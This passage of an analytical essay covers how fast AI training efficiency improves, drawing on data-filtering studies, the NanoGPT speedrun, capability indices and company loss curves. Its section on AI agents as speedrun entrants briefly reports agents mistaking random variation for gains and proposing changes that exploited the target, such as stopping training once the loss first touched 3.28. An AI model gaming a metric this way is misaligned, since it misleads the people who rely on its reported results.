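All the models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones may gain less from filtering, because a small model has little room for useless text while a large one can learn from more varied material. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that keeping only the best 3% of the text worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, but on its fitted curves, keeping 30% is better at 10²³. Strict filtering also limits the supply of text. The best 10% of one large corpus comes to 630 billion tokens, so a developer who wants to train on 15 trillion would have to repeat it about 24 times. But the Apple team's filtered data still had an advantage at about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

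Small runs may also understate the value of model recipes. Many changes since 2019 were meant to make larger runs possible, by keeping training stable or reducing the memory it needs. At 10¹⁹ FLOP the old recipe mostly works, so a change that prevents failures saves little or no compute. On a far larger run the old recipe might fail, and the gain would have no finite value, as when an old solver never finishes. The researchers think model research contributed mainly by making larger runs possible, rather than by saving compute. Data's lead over recipes could therefore shrink or even reverse at the frontier.

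The result also depends on the corpora and the benchmarks. The Pile, a large and varied collection that includes medical papers, patents, court opinions and program code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Most of that material probably helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions in English, though a programming benchmark might have favoured the Pile. If the series had started with the Pile, the gain from data would have exceeded 12.0×. Among the recipes, GPT-NeoX similarly scored below the older GPT-2 at 10¹⁹ FLOP on the ten benchmarks but had a lower loss on a set of web text.

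Most of the corpora were selected from the same web archive, so the measured gains came largely from choosing better parts of a limited stock of text. Developers can't keep making gains this way indefinitely. The experiment didn't cover synthetic data or material that developers paid experts to write, so it may underestimate the total contribution of data.

### DataComp-LM

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that compares training data while keeping the model and training code fixed. Entrants select text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens or, in a separate category, add other sources. AlgoPerf instead fixes the data and lets entrants change the training algorithm.

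Their own dataset did well at larger scales than the 2026 experiment. A model with 7 billion parameters beat the similarly sized Llama 2 by 5 points on MMLU with 7 times less compute. A longer run scored 64% on MMLU, close to Llama 3 8B's 66%, with 6.6 times less compute. The other developers' models also used different recipes, so the reduction in compute doesn't come from data alone. It also depends on the test. The first model roughly matched Llama 2 on an average of 22 tasks (48.9 against 49.2) but scored lower over all 53 tasks (31.8 against 34.1).

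The experiments with a fixed recipe isolate the effect of data better. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise text resembling a set of good examples, then kept the top 10%. A model trained on that text scored 35.7 on the 22 tasks when the good examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were questions and answers from a Reddit forum and an instruction dataset. They also found that human judgements of quality helped little in choosing text. The most useful text may have been closer to the question-answering format of many of the tests.

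Li and colleagues call better data and better training settings "orthogonal", but their results show an interaction.

| Learning rate | Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | MMLU | 25.4 | 29.2 | 3.8 |
| High | MMLU | 25.5 | 38.3 | 12.8 |
| Low | 22 tasks | 38.3 | 41.0 | 2.7 |
| High | 22 tasks | 39.7 | 44.1 | 4.4 |

Filtering helped more with the better learning rate, whereas in the 2026 experiment the two improvements together saved less compute than the product of their separate savings. MMLU exaggerates the interaction between filtering and learning rate, because guessing gives 25% on its four-option questions and neither unfiltered model had learned enough for the test to detect the benefit of a better learning rate. But the interaction also appears on the 22 tasks, where scores were well above chance.

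*Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares architectures using one strong data mixture for all 64 of its models, on the grounds that better data lets a model learn more skills within the same budget and so makes architectural differences more meaningful. If so, a recipe's measured gain depends on the data the researchers hold fixed.

The ranking of datasets seems more stable than the size of the gains. The ranking stayed much the same when Li and colleagues changed the training settings and when they replaced the Transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture.

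### Comparing models trained on different data

Researchers can use loss to compare recipes trained on the same text, but not to compare datasets fairly, because some text is easier to predict. A model trained on thousands of nearly identical product pages would have a very low loss on more of those pages without having learned much. Testing every model on one shared text avoids this problem but favours the training corpus most like that text. For example, adding Wikipedia to the training data improves scores on WikiText.

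*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) used more than 6,000 saved versions of models to study how loss on general text relates to loss on test questions. Changing the training data shifted this relationship substantially, while changing the architecture, even from a Transformer to Mamba, had little effect. Two models with similar losses should therefore do about equally well on the tests if they were trained on the same data, but may not if their training data differed. This supports using loss to compare model recipes, and explains why the 2026 experiment had to use benchmarks.

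Benchmarks have their own bias toward training data that resembles the test. The Apple team's filter selected text for its similarity to ten benchmarks. At the largest scale, its models had the best average on those ten, 66.5 against 64.8 for Li and colleagues' filter. On 39 other benchmarks, they scored lower, 44.2 against 46.3. A forecaster who saw only one of these results would count the new filter as a gain or a loss in efficiency, depending on which result it was.

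In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any practice that uses knowledge of the evaluation during training. They don't consider it cheating, and it differs from leakage, in which the actual test questions end up in the training data. On MMLU, newer models appear to use compute more efficiently than older ones, but when they adjusted for training on the test task, old and new models followed the same scaling law. The apparent efficiency gain on that benchmark therefore came from preparing models for that kind of question.

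The saving is real for someone who wants a model to answer such questions, but it is a poor basis for forecasting performance on other tasks. Some of the 12.0× may be of this kind. Developers of recent corpora often choose their filters by training small models and checking benchmark scores, and the 2026 experiment scored its models on common benchmarks. To find out how much of the gain is general, researchers would need to repeat the comparison on tasks that were not used to choose the data.

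## Training speedruns: machine learning with target, data and hardware fixed

Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model to a set loss in the least time. They all use the same kind of machine and the same text, which avoids the problem of comparing datasets. This is about as close as machine learning comes to running old and new solvers on MIPLIB, although the speedrun has only one problem instance.

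### The rules

The task in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) is to train a neural network to a loss of 3.28 or less on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters and took 45 minutes to train in May 2024. Entrants can change the architecture, the optimizer, the settings and the code, but not the stream of tokens. Because the loss varies from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show that the average meets the target (p < 0.01).

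In January 2025, when the record was 2.99 minutes, one entrant reached the target in 2.77 minutes with a more compact vocabulary. Jordan listed the run as notable but didn't count it because of the rule about tokens.

An entrant who finds a way to lower the loss can use it to shorten the training. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) gives an example from May 2026. Cutting 30 of the 1,440 scheduled steps saved 1.6 seconds but left the loss at 3.283, above the target. A small addition to the attention layers then lowered the loss enough to meet the target with the same cut. The addition took time to compute, so the net saving was about 0.6 seconds.

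The recorded times leave out some preparation. In early 2025, compiling the code for the first time took around five minutes, longer than the training run, and wasn't timed. After the 21st record, the organisers banned a compiler setting that cut training by about three seconds but required some 25 minutes of untimed preparation. They also started timing ten previously untimed steps. The same code went from 176 to 179.8 seconds, as Brunborg recounts in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026). A new version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, added another second, and a later version cut 4.2 seconds.

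Even the hardware is only approximately fixed. One version of the code took about 86 seconds on H100s from one rental company and roughly 82 seconds on the official machines. Most records improve on the previous one by less than that difference.

### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's baseline |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Tuned learning rate, newer position encoding |
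| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new optimizer |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | FlexAttention, a faster way to compute attention |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Several changes to attention and Muon |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | Many small changes |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | Many small changes |
| June 2026 | 77.5 seconds | Changes found by an automated research system |
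| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | Hints from short sequences of tokens |

Between May 2024 and January 2025, training became 15 times faster, a doubling every two months, although no records were set between early June and October. The record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Speed doubled only once in the roughly 13 months from February 2025, when the organisers retimed the record, to March 2026. That doubling time happens to match the one from Bixby's chain of solver releases, and is about a third of the 42 months from the direct comparison of solvers since 2001.

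METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sorted the first 77 records by the origin of their ideas and found a likely reason for the slowdown. Techniques imported from existing papers or libraries contributed a factor of 6.7 to the total 31× gain, adapted techniques a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The early entrants were mostly working through a backlog of existing ideas, as the CPLEX developers were in 1998.

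Karpathy trained the baseline model in 2024, but its design is essentially from 2019, so Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* spreads the same gain of about 30× over the seven years from 2019 to 2026. That gives 1.61× a year, or a doubling every 17 or 18 months, compared with every four or five months if counted from 2024. The slower rate is the better estimate of how fast the field found these methods, since most of the early techniques were already known when the contest began. It is also close to the 16-month doubling time for AlexNet.

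In a follow-up study, METR (2026) estimated the human effort behind the records, using interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the time each change took. After January 2025, each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, a figure that hardly changed as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. Before then, a 1% improvement had taken less than a tenth as much work. The estimates are rough, and they exclude the work of outside researchers whose papers the entrants used.

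At 16 hours for each 1%, halving the training time takes about 70 improvements and 1,100 hours of work. One person working full-time could do that in about seven months, and ten people might do it in three weeks if they could divide the work perfectly. The doubling time in months therefore depends heavily on how many people are working. The same is presumably true of solvers, but few studies record the hours.

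Progress sped up again in 2026. The record fell from 86 seconds in March to 39.9 by late October, a doubling of speed about every six months. Brunborg then cut it to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints retrieved with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. This change added 2.6 doublings, more than all the other records since the start of 2025 combined. The doubling time since February 2025 is just under ten months without Brunborg's change and about four and a half months with it.

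Presumably the hints help because the model has fewer common phrases to learn from scratch. A larger model that trains for longer learns those phrases anyway, so it would probably gain much less. Similarly, a solver's speed-up on a single instance may not carry over to other instances.

### Fewer operations or faster ones

Better optimizers and architectures mostly save time by reducing the number of operations. Better kernels (the low-level programs that run on the chip), lower-precision arithmetic and faster communication between chips speed up the operations instead, so a FLOP count doesn't include these gains.

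Gundlach used AI models to estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that the FLOP fell almost as fast as the training time, so everything else contributed only about 1.1× over the whole period. The published token counts provide a rough check. Karpathy's baseline needed 10 billion tokens and the three-minute version needed 0.73 billion, about 14 times fewer, while the training time fell 15-fold. If each token took about as many operations as before, that also leaves about 1.1× for everything else.

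This is surprising because several records from systems work each gained more than that. In October and November 2024, spreading Muon's extra calculations across the chips cut the record from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes, and a PyTorch update cut it to 12.0. Lower-precision arithmetic later cut it from 8.2 to 7.8. Together these three changes made training about 1.3× faster. The most likely explanation is that some of the new methods also slowed the chips down, and systems work recovered the lost speed. Muon is the clearest case, since the first of the three changes only reduced computing time that Muon had added.

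Systems work mattered more during the slow period. The first four improvements after the retiming cut the time from 180.8 to 173.8 seconds. Three were changes to communication between the chips, and the fourth was a PyTorch update that accounted for more than half of the saving.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post by Steven Byrnes, argues that gains of this kind have a limit. A training run that already uses 40% of a chip's peak speed can become at most 2.5 times faster through better use of the chip, and nobody can store a number in less than one bit. Byrnes guesses that systems work might gain 20× over a hasty first version, but perhaps 3× once developers have made the easy improvements. New chips keep creating more of this work. If utilisation drops when a company doubles its chips, engineers have to bring it back up, but doing so produces no measurable gain in efficiency.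 Solver developers face a similar problem when they redesign a program to use more processor cores.

Very short runs create another problem for the contest. Gundlach expects fixed overhead, such as loading the data, to take up a growing share of the time, and suggests measuring FLOP and the amount of training data instead. This advice seems sound for a run of 6.7 seconds.

### DAWNBench, AlgoPerf and other contests

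Hernandez and Brown cite a 184-fold fall in DAWNBench training costs, which also comes from the start of a contest, the first year after its announcement in 2017. Costs halved about every seven weeks, similar to the rate in the first eight months of the NanoGPT speedrun. Another year at that rate would have cut the cost from $12.60 to seven cents. Such a rate can't last, and part of the fall came from cheaper hardware.

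AlgoPerf also fixes the network, and its first winner was about 28% faster than the baseline. The NanoGPT speedrun has a separate optimizer track with a similar restriction, where entrants try to reach the target in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that the best human entry needs 2,600 steps and a well-tuned baseline needs 3,290, a gain of 27%. The two gains are similar partly by coincidence, since the baselines differ and AlgoPerf's entrants must use one algorithm for many tasks. But both results suggest that researchers who can change only the training algorithm find modest gains over a good baseline, and that much of the 31× came from being able to change everything at once.

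*Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a newer contest for models that make predictions from tables of data. The record time on one GPU fell 81-fold, from 74.32 to 0.92 minutes, while the number of artificial datasets used for training fell 22-fold. Here too, most of the gain came from learning more from each dataset, and only about 3.7× came from processing the datasets faster.

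### GPT-2 for $73

Karpathy's nanochat project has a different target: matching the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), estimated that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training the model in 2019, using 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week at $8 an hour each. In January 2026, nanochat reached a slightly higher score in about three hours on eight H100s, for around $73. The cost fell by a factor of 600, or 2.5 per year.

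The target is fixed, but the data and hardware differ. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat uses web pages filtered for educational value. The table takes Byrnes's untested guess at how the 600× divides up and converts each part into a doubling time over the seven years.

| Source of the saving | Guess | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 32 months |
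| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 36 months |
| Systems work | 2.5× | 64 months |
| Better data | 8× | 28 months |
| All together | 600× | 9 months |

If the guess is right, learning algorithms improved only slightly faster than integer programming solvers have since 2001, and the nine-month total is mostly due to things a solver test would exclude.

A FLOP count gives a partial check. The log for nanochat puts the January run at 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 100 billion tokens in total, as Karpathy believes, the usual formula gives

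6 × 1.5 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

So nanochat used about 21 times fewer operations, and each operation was about 28 times cheaper. Byrnes's guess implies 40× fewer operations (5 × 8) and 15× cheaper ones (6 × 2.5). The guess of 6× for hardware looks reasonable. Gundlach puts the hardware improvement between 2019 and 2024 at around 10×, but this uses the H100's advertised peak speed, which the chip reaches in 8-bit arithmetic. At the more usual 16-bit precision the chip is half as fast, so the improvement is between five and six times. Systems work would then have contributed about 5×, twice Byrnes's guess, and algorithms and data about 21× instead of 40×.

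I wouldn't press this too far, because the estimate of GPT-2's training compute may be badly off. Gundlach thinks the true figure could be three times higher or lower, since OpenAI never published how many passes it made through the training text.

### Larger models

A record on a model with 124 million parameters is useful to developers only if the improvement also works on larger models. Jordan tested this by scaling up the speedrun code of 18 October 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters. The larger model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, at a cost of $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. Karpathy's version therefore cost about 2.5 times as much, whereas on the small model that day's code was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the baseline. The two tests have different targets, but most of the gain seems to have carried over.

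A medium track covers models of about 350 million parameters. Gundlach found similar but slightly smaller gains there, and no clear sign of an invention whose advantage grows with scale, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. Jordan expects some techniques not to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as capping the model's output values.

The Muon optimizer is the best evidence that a speedrun can produce something of wider use. Jordan's team had worked out much of its design in an earlier contest to train small image classifiers quickly on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. In the NanoGPT speedrun, Muon needed about a third less training data than the standard optimizer. It was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

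Small contests can also miss improvements that would help larger models. djdumpling's team tried several optimizers that rely on slowly changing averages of past steps, and all of them failed. According to the team, these averages need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, and the run is shorter than that. An entrant has no reason to keep such a method, even if it would save a lot of compute in a million-step run.

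Gundlach compared the speedrun's rate with the controlled experiments on older and newer model designs. For 2019 to 2023, the experiments show a gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun's yearly rate would give 6.77×. Some of the difference may come from tricks that work only at one size or from tuning to this target. Gundlach also thinks the experiments probably left out some useful inventions.

### AI agents as entrants

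By March 2026, the official history credited AI agents with four records, each shared with a human. METR judged all four fairly shallow, though not obviously shallower than recent human improvements. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug that human entrants had overlooked for months.

METR then ran six models autonomously, starting from the 78th record and spending up to $10,000 on each. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made only apparent progress because they treated random variation as improvement. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained about 1.5% and 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted around 70% of their ideas. He rejected some that exploited the target, such as ending the run as soon as the loss touched 3.28.

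Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that an automated system cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds in June. On the optimizer track, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Claude and Codex agents completed about 10,000 runs in two weeks. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. But both agents built on methods that humans had published during the contest, and when the researchers required new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline.

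Prime Intellect later removed internet access and tested 18 models in 153 runs. The best, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, 82% of the way to the human record. None of the models found a fundamentally new method. They mostly tried the same ideas, and the stronger ones did better because they repeated borderline experiments and retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the code.

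This kind of patient work took METR's human contributors 16 hours for each 1% improvement. If agents can do more of it cheaply, the record could fall more each month even if each improvement takes as much work as before. A trend based on the years of mostly human effort would then underestimate progress.

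## Frontier models: test loss and capability indices

Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun try to match a loss that Karpathy's model already reached. A company training a frontier model wants it to do things no model has done before, so there is no earlier training run to compare its compute use with. Hernandez and Brown suspected that most algorithmic progress consists of new capabilities like these and that their method did not measure it.

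### Gains before a capability exists

The 44× gain on ImageNet is measured from AlexNet, so it excludes AlexNet's own improvement over earlier methods. Nobody tried scaling up those methods to the same accuracy, so the size of that improvement is unknown. Hernandez and Brown suggest that new capabilities might represent gains of 100× or more, in which case 44× strongly underestimates progress in image classification.

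Hernandez and Brown also argue from an extreme case. At one time, the only known way to play Go well was to search through every possible game, which no real computer could finish. The first strong Go program was astronomically more efficient than that search, and the eightfold gain from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero is tiny by comparison. They take this as some support for the idea that efficiency often improves faster before a capability first appears than afterwards.

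The argument works better for the total gain than for the rate, because progress from brute force has no starting date. Their guess of 1,000× for AlphaGo is easier to convert to a rate, because the older system they had in mind dates from 2013 and AlphaGo from 2016. Efficiency would have doubled every three to four months, about four times as fast as on ImageNet. But they picked this example knowing that a breakthrough had happened. For a capability that nobody has reached, we can't tell whether the next 1,000× will take three years or thirty.

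Solver researchers have the same gap in their data, since a newly solved instance has no earlier solving time to compare against. They can at least count such instances, but nobody has a list of the capabilities that AI systems still lack.

### Old levels and new levels

A better training method lets a developer reach an old level of performance with less compute, or a new level with the same compute. If capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the two gains are linked. Write capability as

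C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much capability a given increase in compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. If a year of progress raises b by Δb, a developer with the same compute gains Δb in capability. A developer who only wants last year's capability can divide the compute by

e^(Δb/k).

The AlexNet and solver measurements are of the second kind. Frontier developers care more about Δb, but measuring it requires a capability scale that can still register improvement after models master a benchmark.

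*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, constructs such a scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b sets how quickly scores rise, and σ is the S-shaped function that Erdil and Besiroglu used for ImageNet. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Few models have taken all the tests, but many have taken several, and these overlaps connect easy old benchmarks with hard new ones. The units are arbitrary. The researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande at 0, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The most capable models have improved by about 0.55 units a year.

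To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, the researchers estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained in different sizes with the same recipe and data. They then calculated b for every model with known compute.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Gain at fixed compute, units per year | Fall in compute at fixed capability, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
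| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20× (7× to 50×) |
| Average k | 0.168 | 0.30 | 6× |

Each of the three families has only four models, and all of them come from Meta. The choice of family changes the gain at fixed compute by a factor of about 1.5, but changes the saving at fixed capability fivefold, because k is in the exponent. Estimates of progress at a new level are therefore less sensitive to k than the multiples that forecasters usually quote.

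On the central estimate, better methods account for 0.30 of the 0.55 units gained each year. The remaining 0.25 would take about 4.5 times more compute each year, which roughly matches the historical growth rate of 4.2×. But "methods" here includes better data, the later stages of training, and any gain from letting a model reason for longer before it answers. F doesn't include the compute used for that extra reasoning.

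Developers might also have trained their models for particular benchmarks. Models did slightly better, by 0.12 units, on benchmarks that leading companies report in their announcements than on benchmarks they don't, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The formula also assumes that progress raises b and leaves k unchanged, so a new method would save the same share of compute at 10²¹ FLOP as at 10²⁵. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM is a reason to doubt this assumption, but the researchers had too few models to test it.

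### Estimates of up to 400× a year

The same researchers also looked for the saving directly. They identified the models within a narrow range of capability that used less compute than any earlier one in that range, and fitted a line through at least three of them.

| Capability range | Models in the range | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 9 | 400× |
| 1.3 to 1.6 | 7 | 300× |
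| 1.4 to 1.7 | 12 | 10× |
| 2.0 to 2.3 | 8 | 2× |
| 2.1 to 2.4 | 6 | 2× |

These are five of the ten ranges, and the median over all ten is around 10×. The two very large estimates come from ranges that largely overlap, so they are hardly independent. Moving the range up by another 0.1 lowers the estimate to 10×. The researchers consider this method quite unreliable and trust the estimate of 6× more.

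The width of the ranges is also a problem. With k at 0.168, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to about six times the compute. If an early model is at the top of a range and one released six months later is at the bottom, the later model could use a sixth of the compute without better methods, and the calculation would still show progress of 36× a year.

MIRI's analysis of catch-up progress, which found a weighted mean of 60× a year, has a similar design. Such fast rates may still be partly real, because catching up is easier than leading. Followers can copy published methods, train on the outputs of better models and choose data for existing benchmarks. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, compute requirements fell by about 9× a year among the models with the best methods for their date, compared with 6× among the most capable models. Distillation doesn't seem to explain much of the overall rate,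 which stayed at around 5× when distilled models were included, though companies often don't disclose which models they distilled.

More recently, *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the small company Magic, reports that Magic's model matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open model, with about 50 times fewer operations, at a cost of roughly $0.5 million. This is a large saving at a level of capability that another model had already reached. Converting it into a yearly rate would repeat the mistake made with Grok 4 and GPT-5 of comparing two companies rather than two dates. Magic then trained with ten times more compute and beat every public open model on its perplexity tests, so the saving carried over to a higher level. The comparison doesn't include closed frontier models.

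*Rosetta Stone* also measured gains directly by comparing models that used about the same amount of compute. Over 19 overlapping ranges of compute, the gain was between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year, with a median of 0.4. Near the top, at around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it was 1.2 units a year, but that figure rests on three models, so it is weak evidence of a sharp acceleration at the frontier.

### OpenAI's loss record

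In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies should compare the loss of their base models, meaning models that have finished pretraining on text but not the later training stages. He released OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's internal code.

OpenAI's own code is a convenient test because a model can't have memorised the answers. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes that quotes OpenAI staff, cites one of them as saying that OpenAI uses this code because it knows the code isn't public.

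Pachocki gives the loss as log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in the test. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

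*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two joined lines to the loss figures for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model.

Loss also fell unevenly within the slow period. It dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, which would have taken more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss then hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which reached 0.876. From GPT-5.3 onwards, loss fell steeply.

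Part of the plateau could come from OpenAI changing its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict, so a model that predicts the code as a whole equally well would go from 0.90 to 1.00. An uncorrected change could hide progress between those two models, though it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026.

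### A fixed test without a fixed problem

OpenAI tested every model on the same code, so its record resembles Bixby's test in that respect. But Bixby also fixed the hardware and timed every release, whereas OpenAI changed the training compute, data and recipe from model to model and has disclosed little about any of them. Raschka writes that he would still love to see the chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

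Even if the compute were known, test loss would still mix the effects of data and recipe, because a model trained on more code will predict code better. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) scored their seven recipes and seven corpora on benchmarks to avoid this problem.

The loss floor is also unknown, and a fall in loss can't be converted into compute without it. As an illustration, the table shows how much more compute an unchanged method would need to lower the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76. It uses the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small modern Transformers.

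| Assumed loss floor | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7× |
| 0.3 | 21× |
| 0.5 | 130× |
| 0.6 | 1,200× |

The exponent is probably different for OpenAI's models and code, which adds uncertainty. Each figure also combines the effects of more compute, better data and better recipes, so it is not an efficiency gain.

OpenAI could turn part of the record into a proper measurement by publishing the training compute of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz observes that the two models have similar losses, so the ratio of their training compute would be the saving at a fixed target, as with AlexNet and EfficientNet, although it would include gains from data.

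### Capability without lower loss

Loss also excludes everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in a reply from the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's own version of the capability index.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
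| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason through problems. Both models have almost the same loss as GPT-4o but are far more capable, and o3 is more capable than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

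The size of this effect is clearer in open models, whose base versions anyone can test. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a rescaled version of the *Rosetta Stone* scale) rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models as a group. Roughly half of the progress (35 to 75%) therefore didn't show up in the loss.

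The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train on more code, which could exaggerate the fall in OpenAI's loss. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and found much the same result for each. This makes the objection less likely to be decisive, but OpenAI may have changed its mix of training data more than the developers of open models did.

### Why loss fell faster in 2026

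If compute grows at a constant rate and nothing else changes, the loss above the floor shrinks by a constant percentage each year. The yearly fall in loss should therefore get smaller, but it became seven times larger, so steady scaling alone can't explain the increase.

The simplest explanation, which gw (2026) argues for in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The fix would also have let the company do several larger runs over the next five or six months, using computing capacity it had been unable to exploit. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation unless a better one is found.

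A rough calculation suggests that ordinary scaling could be enough. At the historical growth rate of 4.2× a year, compute would have grown about 150-fold in the three and a half years after GPT-4. If the loss floor is 0.5, the whole fall to 0.76 is equivalent to about a 130-fold increase in compute, so ordinary scaling could explain all of it, although the progress would have come late. If the floor is 0.6, the fall is equivalent to a 1,200-fold increase, and better data or methods must have supplied the remaining factor of eight.

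AI systems may also have sped up the research. According to Pachocki, they have begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms. But he says an avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so the main effect would come after the break. We can't tell from the loss figures alone whether research sped up or OpenAI applied a backlog of research all at once.

Anthropic's record makes an explanation based only on OpenAI's troubles less convincing. Kaplan published a loss curve that runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, with a sharp drop at the November model. Anthropic tests on its own code, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their levels. One sharp drop in an unreleased model is weak evidence of a shared cause, and it came about nine months after the break in OpenAI's curve.

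机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, often much less. At least three models in the *Rosetta Stone* data, which ends in 2025, had used several times more than that. Anthropic's progress in 2026 therefore seems to owe a lot to better data and methods. But an upper limit on compute isn't enough to calculate a rate of improvement, and a figure for a single run presumably leaves out the compute used for experiments and for generating data.

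Capability indices also have breaks. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, frontier progress sped up in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The test used to find such breaks raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration, but the date is close to the arrival of reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and both may have done so by adopting the same invention, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, at different times. If so, the later speed-up isn't evidence that the whole field keeps accelerating.

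Grace found that progress in the classical fields was fairly smooth on the scale of years, but a record with a plateau of almost three years clearly isn't smooth. Capability rose throughout that plateau because reinforcement learning brought large gains while pretraining brought few. An index that combines the two can look smooth even when each advances in jumps, just as averaging over 1,892 problems hid some of the unevenness in solver progress. That progress included a tenfold gain in CPLEX in 1998, which came from applying a backlog of research at once.

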